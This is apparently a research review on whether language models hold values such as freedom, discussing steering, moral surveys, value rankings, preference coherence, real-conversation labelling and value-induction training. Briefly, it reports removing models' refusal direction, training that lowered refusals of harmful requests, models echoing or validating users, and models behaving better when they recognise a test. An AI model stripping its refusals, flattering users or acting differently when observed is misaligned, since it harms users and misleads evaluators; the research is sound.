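A model's reported values can also depend on what it has learned to say about itself. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, using three small open assistants, one from the Llama 3 family and two from Gemma 2. In one condition, they removed the direction in the models' activations that separates refusing a harmful request from complying with it. In the other, they steered the activations along a direction that separates claims to be conscious from denials.

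Both changes made the models more likely to call themselves conscious. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose from 2.3 to 4.6 when the researchers removed the refusal direction, and to 7.2 when they added the consciousness direction. The models also attributed more mind to other things. The table compares their ratings with those of 500 Americans.

| Thing rated | Unchanged models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
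|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |

Kim and colleagues then gave the models 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the proportions of people who chose them. Steering towards consciousness brought the models closer to people in all five areas, though least on freedom. On a question about how much control respondents felt they had over their lives, the models' average answer rose from 0.10 to 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for people.

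A language model has no job or marriage to feel in control of, so a more human answer to that question is not a more accurate self-report. The table also suggests a less interesting explanation for the survey results, that steering may have made the models readier to endorse whatever a question asked about. After steering, they rated everything at about 7 and hardly distinguished animals from machines, which moved their ratings much further from people's on three of the four rows. Most Americans say that they believe in God and an afterlife, and feel in control of their lives, so models that endorsed things more readily would look more human on those questions. Steering with the same strength along random directions would have helped to test this, but Kim and colleagues do not report such a comparison for the survey.

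The researchers checked that the models' reasoning stayed about as accurate as before, so the steering had not simply broken them. They acknowledge that they have not shown that claims of consciousness cause the other changes. Even so, a developer who trains a model to deny being conscious may unintentionally change what it says about freedom. Those statements would then partly reflect the developer's decision about how the model should talk about consciousness.

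### Questionnaires about liberty

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models a survey of 116 short scenarios that psychologists had already given to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents rate how wrong the act in each scenario is, from 0 to 4. Most of the acts violate one of the six moral foundations. In one liberty scenario, a man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party.

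On average, the models rated violations of liberty, care and fairness as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human averages because they gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty. Since models from the same company tended to resemble each other, Kirgis suspects that assistant training explains much of the pattern, but he cannot tell from his data when in training it arose.

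Models therefore tend to condemn violations of liberty. But a model gives up nothing by condemning the fiancé, and someone could condemn him under almost any conception of freedom. Kirgis also cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers to these scenarios were significantly inconsistent with their answers to a more abstract questionnaire about which considerations matter morally. For example, a model might rate liberty as very important to right and wrong and then judge the fiancé leniently.

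Questionnaires can also mislabel what they measure. To avoid relying on anyone's impression of which values a text expresses, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, collected questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. About 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and also completed a standard questionnaire about their values. An answer counted as a measure of a value only if its similarity ratings clearly correlated with how strongly the raters held that value.

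When researchers first asked GPT-4o to write answers expressing particular values, only about 11 per cent matched the intended value. A model can evidently write something that sounds like a defence of independence but doesn't reflect what independent-minded people think.

Han and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Across 44 models, they found that the models' ratings favoured benevolence, security and self-direction. Self-direction, which means independence of thought and action, is the closest of the ten to freedom. But it concerns how someone wants to live, and a person can value his own independence while denying his wife hers. A high score for self-direction is therefore weak evidence that a model would protect anyone else's freedom.

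### Putting values in order

Ratings allow a model to rate everything as important. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people and 12 models had to prioritize 140 moral statements. People sorted the statements into nine columns of fixed size, with only eight places in the top column. Models ranked all 140, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

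The people's answers fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Only five people clearly fit the last. A model that put protecting others above liberty would therefore have shared that priority with many of the people.

To compare models with people, the researchers mapped which statements tended to rise or fall together in the rankings. No model's map matched the human one well. The best scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). However, the human map came from differences between people, while each model's map came from differences between repeated runs of that model. Random variation between runs need not resemble human disagreement, even if the model's usual priorities are quite similar to people's.

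In a simpler baseline comparison, the researchers correlated each model's average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation for each model. The typical figure was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities differed considerably from those of the people in the study.

Rewording the instructions also changed the order. When GPT-5.1 repeated the task with the same wording, two of its rankings correlated at about 0.48. Averaging three runs should remove much of that variation, and by a standard formula two such averages should correlate at about 0.7. But when the researchers paraphrased the prompt and averaged three runs for each wording, the averages for different wordings correlated at only 0.10 or 0.30, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Rewording therefore seems to have changed the rankings well beyond the ordinary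 variation between runs, at least for this model.

Two of the Qwen models, by contrast, produced exactly the same ranking in every run. This consistency might reflect firm priorities, but a model that ordered the list by some arbitrary rule would be equally consistent.

### Coherent preferences between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues argued that larger models have coherent preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, drawn from a wide range, and checked whether the answers were consistent with each other. For example, a model that prefers a prisoner's release to a gift of money, and the money to a new mug, should also prefer the release to the mug.

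They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing outcome *A* over outcome *B* is

*P*(*A* over *B*) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²))

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Suppose the release has an average utility of 1, the money has 0, and each has a variance of one half. The fraction is then 1, and the predicted probability of choosing the release is about 84 per cent. This kind of formula described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices, and the larger models less often went round in circles by preferring *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

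*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason for caution about the preferences that researchers attribute to models in studies of cultural values. These preferences were highly unstable when the format of the question changed, and a model's apparent agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others.

Both findings could be correct, because a model might make coherent choices in one format and different but equally coherent choices in another. People do something similar when they choose a holiday if asked which to take, but reject the same one if asked which to cancel. But someone who values freedom should respond to its loss however the choice is worded. To show that models hold values in this sense, researchers would have to find the same priorities across formats as well as coherence within one.

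Even if a model's stated preferences were coherent, that would not be enough to show that it has values. A shop's price list ranks thousands of goods consistently, but the list has no values. The preferences would also have to guide what the model does when it is not answering a questionnaire.

### Values in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own users' conversations in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the answer required interpretation and did not rest mainly on facts. To protect users' privacy, another copy of Claude read the conversations and listed the values the assistant had stated or shown, each in a few words.

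The researchers define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If someone complains that her job does not suit her and the assistant suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The method produced 3,307 labels. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations) and professionalism (22.9 per cent).

Neither freedom nor autonomy was among the ten most common labels. The tenth, accuracy, appeared in 5.3 per cent of conversations, so no single label for freedom or autonomy could have appeared in more. The total for all such labels could be higher, because the method counted personal autonomy, patient autonomy, learner autonomy and team autonomy separately. A low total would be weak evidence about whether Claude valued freedom, because requests such as help with a marketing plan rarely threaten anyone's liberty.

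The label "human agency" was especially common in discussions of the ethics of technology, and labels such as "user autonomy" were especially common when users expressed a wish for self-reliance. When a user expressed concern for patient autonomy, Claude expressed the same value in 60.7 per cent of cases. This could be agreement or a tendency to echo the user. A better test would be a conversation in which a daughter asks how to move her father into a care home and never mentions what he wants. If the assistant asked about his wishes, it would be raising his autonomy unprompted.

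Resistance is also better evidence of values than support, because an assistant trained to be helpful normally does what the user asks. Claude strongly resisted users' values in only 3 per cent of conversations. "Creative freedom" was among the values it disproportionately resisted, often citing ethical boundaries or the prevention of harm. Many of these users seem to have wanted harmful or explicit content. In other conversations, Claude strongly supported creative freedom. We would expect a system that had only learned a preference for the word "freedom" to approve of anything a user called freedom, but Claude did not.

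The labels are somewhat uncertain. Human reviewers accepted 98.8 per cent of the labels for the assistant's values in a sample of 80 conversations, but they were judging lists that Claude had already produced, and the researchers did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues also describe a problem with writing that users request. If Claude writes a prayer, the label may be "religious devotion", even though Claude may only be following instructions. Similarly, a campaign speech about liberty might be counted as the assistant expressing liberty as a value.

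### Training a model to express a value

Developers can try to give a model a value deliberately. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried this with 15 values, including honesty, justice and privacy, but not freedom or autonomy. They used a language model to label the values expressed in existing collections of paired answers. For justice, for example, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed justice, and trained models to prefer that answer. They did this with eight versions of open models, some plain text predictors and some already trained as assistants.

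They then had the models write about political issues, in forms ranging from essays to bad raps, and counted how often the intended value appeared. In the assistant version of one Mistral model, the average rate was 2.8 per cent before any change. Training alone raised it only to 4.5 per cent, but an instruction to express the value raised it to 42.9 per cent, and the two together raised it to 48.8 per cent. In the text predictor from the same family, the instruction alone hardly changed the rate, but training raised it from 1.6 to 10.5 per cent.

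Since one instruction can make an assistant express almost any of these values, how often it expresses freedom is a poor measure of how much it values freedom. The counts are also uncertain. When people checked the labels, they found the intended value in about 77 per cent of the answers on average, but in only 38 per cent when that value was empathy.

The side effects are more interesting because the training did not target them. Models trained on justice also expressed fairness more often, and models trained on creativity expressed innovation. Training on any of the 15 values made the models' language more empathetic and more likely to validate what the user said. Training on empathy, honesty or respect for the law made them refuse more harmful requests. Training on creativity made them refuse fewer, and had a larger effect than training on deception or violence. Assistants trained to express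 honesty did somewhat better on a test of truthfulness than before, which suggests that training on a value can affect more than vocabulary.

We can't infer from this how training a model to favour answers that praise freedom would change its behaviour. The model might become more reluctant to help a man track his wife's phone, or it might just as easily become more willing, on the ground that he is free to do as he likes. Creativity seems to have had the second kind of effect, since training models to favour it made them less safe even though most people regard it as harmless.

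### The claim that models have an intrinsic value system

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that LLMs do. They define a model's values as the hidden, stable structure of preferences reflected in its subjective judgements across many contexts. To look for this structure, they questioned 106 models 150,000 times each, across 625 scenarios. They scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values, and did the same for about 95,000 World Values Survey participants.

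The models' scores formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most of the leading commercial models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which includes about one person in ten and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Self-direction was among the three most prominent values for 12 of the 22 models listed individually. Han and colleagues also found that models favoured self-direction, so this result does not seem to depend on a single survey. Achievement was among the top three values for half of those 22 models, but Han and colleagues found it to be a low priority. This may be because the two studies tested different sets of models, but different instruments can also find different values.

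Zhang and colleagues base much of their case for an inner value system on two tendencies. A model's answers to subjective questions vary from one attempt to the next, which they call swing, but the answers stay around a centre that is hard to move, which they call rigidity. Their first illustration is a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged to a tweet. The models often gave different answers to the same tweet, yet they gave their most common answers more often than those answers were correct. This shows a bias, but overusing certain emojis is hardly a moral or political value.

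The wider survey is more relevant, but it has a similar weakness. A loaded die also gives results that vary around a stable centre, without preferring any number. The researchers ask whether a model's answers come from a stable core or from random text generation. The answers could also come from stable habits that the model learned in training but that don't affect its other choices.

Their own results also cast doubt on how rigid the centre is. They measured what it took to shift each of the ten values in two small models, and a prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases, including self-direction in both models. Yet they describe models' values as largely impervious to changes made while a model is running. Situations that put pressure on a model, such as economic hardship or a strict hierarchy, also moved some scores substantially, while benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's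 welfare) stayed fairly steady.

The study supports only the conclusion that models differ from people and from each other in the answers they tend to give about values. If those answers express beliefs, a model with a high score might satisfy the account on which valuing freedom is believing that freedom is valuable. A high score would not be enough for Scheffler's account, because the survey did not look for emotions or any tendency to act, or for Lewis's, which requires a desire about one's own desires. On the dispositional account, the survey partly tests judgement but does not test choice or response. The prompt results count against even this partial evidence of judgement for self-direction in the two small models.

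### Stated values and conduct

On the dispositional account, we should compare what a model says it values with what it does when that value is at stake. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of this "value–action gap" by Shen and colleagues (2025), which compared the values models stated with the actions they selected in particular situations. The two often didn't match, which is a reason not to predict a model's conduct from its survey answers. But selecting an action from a list is still a kind of survey answer, and a model might act differently if a user gave it the task.

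To test whether a model values freedom, researchers could first ask it to rank freedom against loyalty, helpfulness and respect for authority, using several wordings and formats. They could then give it ordinary tasks that affect someone's freedom without mentioning it. For example, the violinist's sponsor might ask for an email ending her sponsorship because she has complained about her hours. In a matching request, the reason would be that the orchestra has closed and she has asked to go home. A model that values freedom should hesitate over the first email and write the second. If it ranks freedom highest but writes both without comment, the violinist can't use its ranking to predict how it will treat her.

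Hesitation would need careful interpretation. Some models might object to any request that mentions immigration, because raters penalised mistakes on that subject, and the second email would help identify these models. Others might lecture the sponsor and then write exactly what he wanted, which would do little to help the violinist. Researchers could also give the model a reason not to object, for example by telling it that the sponsor will rate its work. A preference for freedom that disappeared under this pressure would resemble the convictions of the minister who defended the press for money.

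The request should also look real. If a model recognises that its values are being tested and behaves better as a result, the researchers will have measured how it behaves under observation. They would learn more by hiding the email among forty routine letters about rehearsals and pay.
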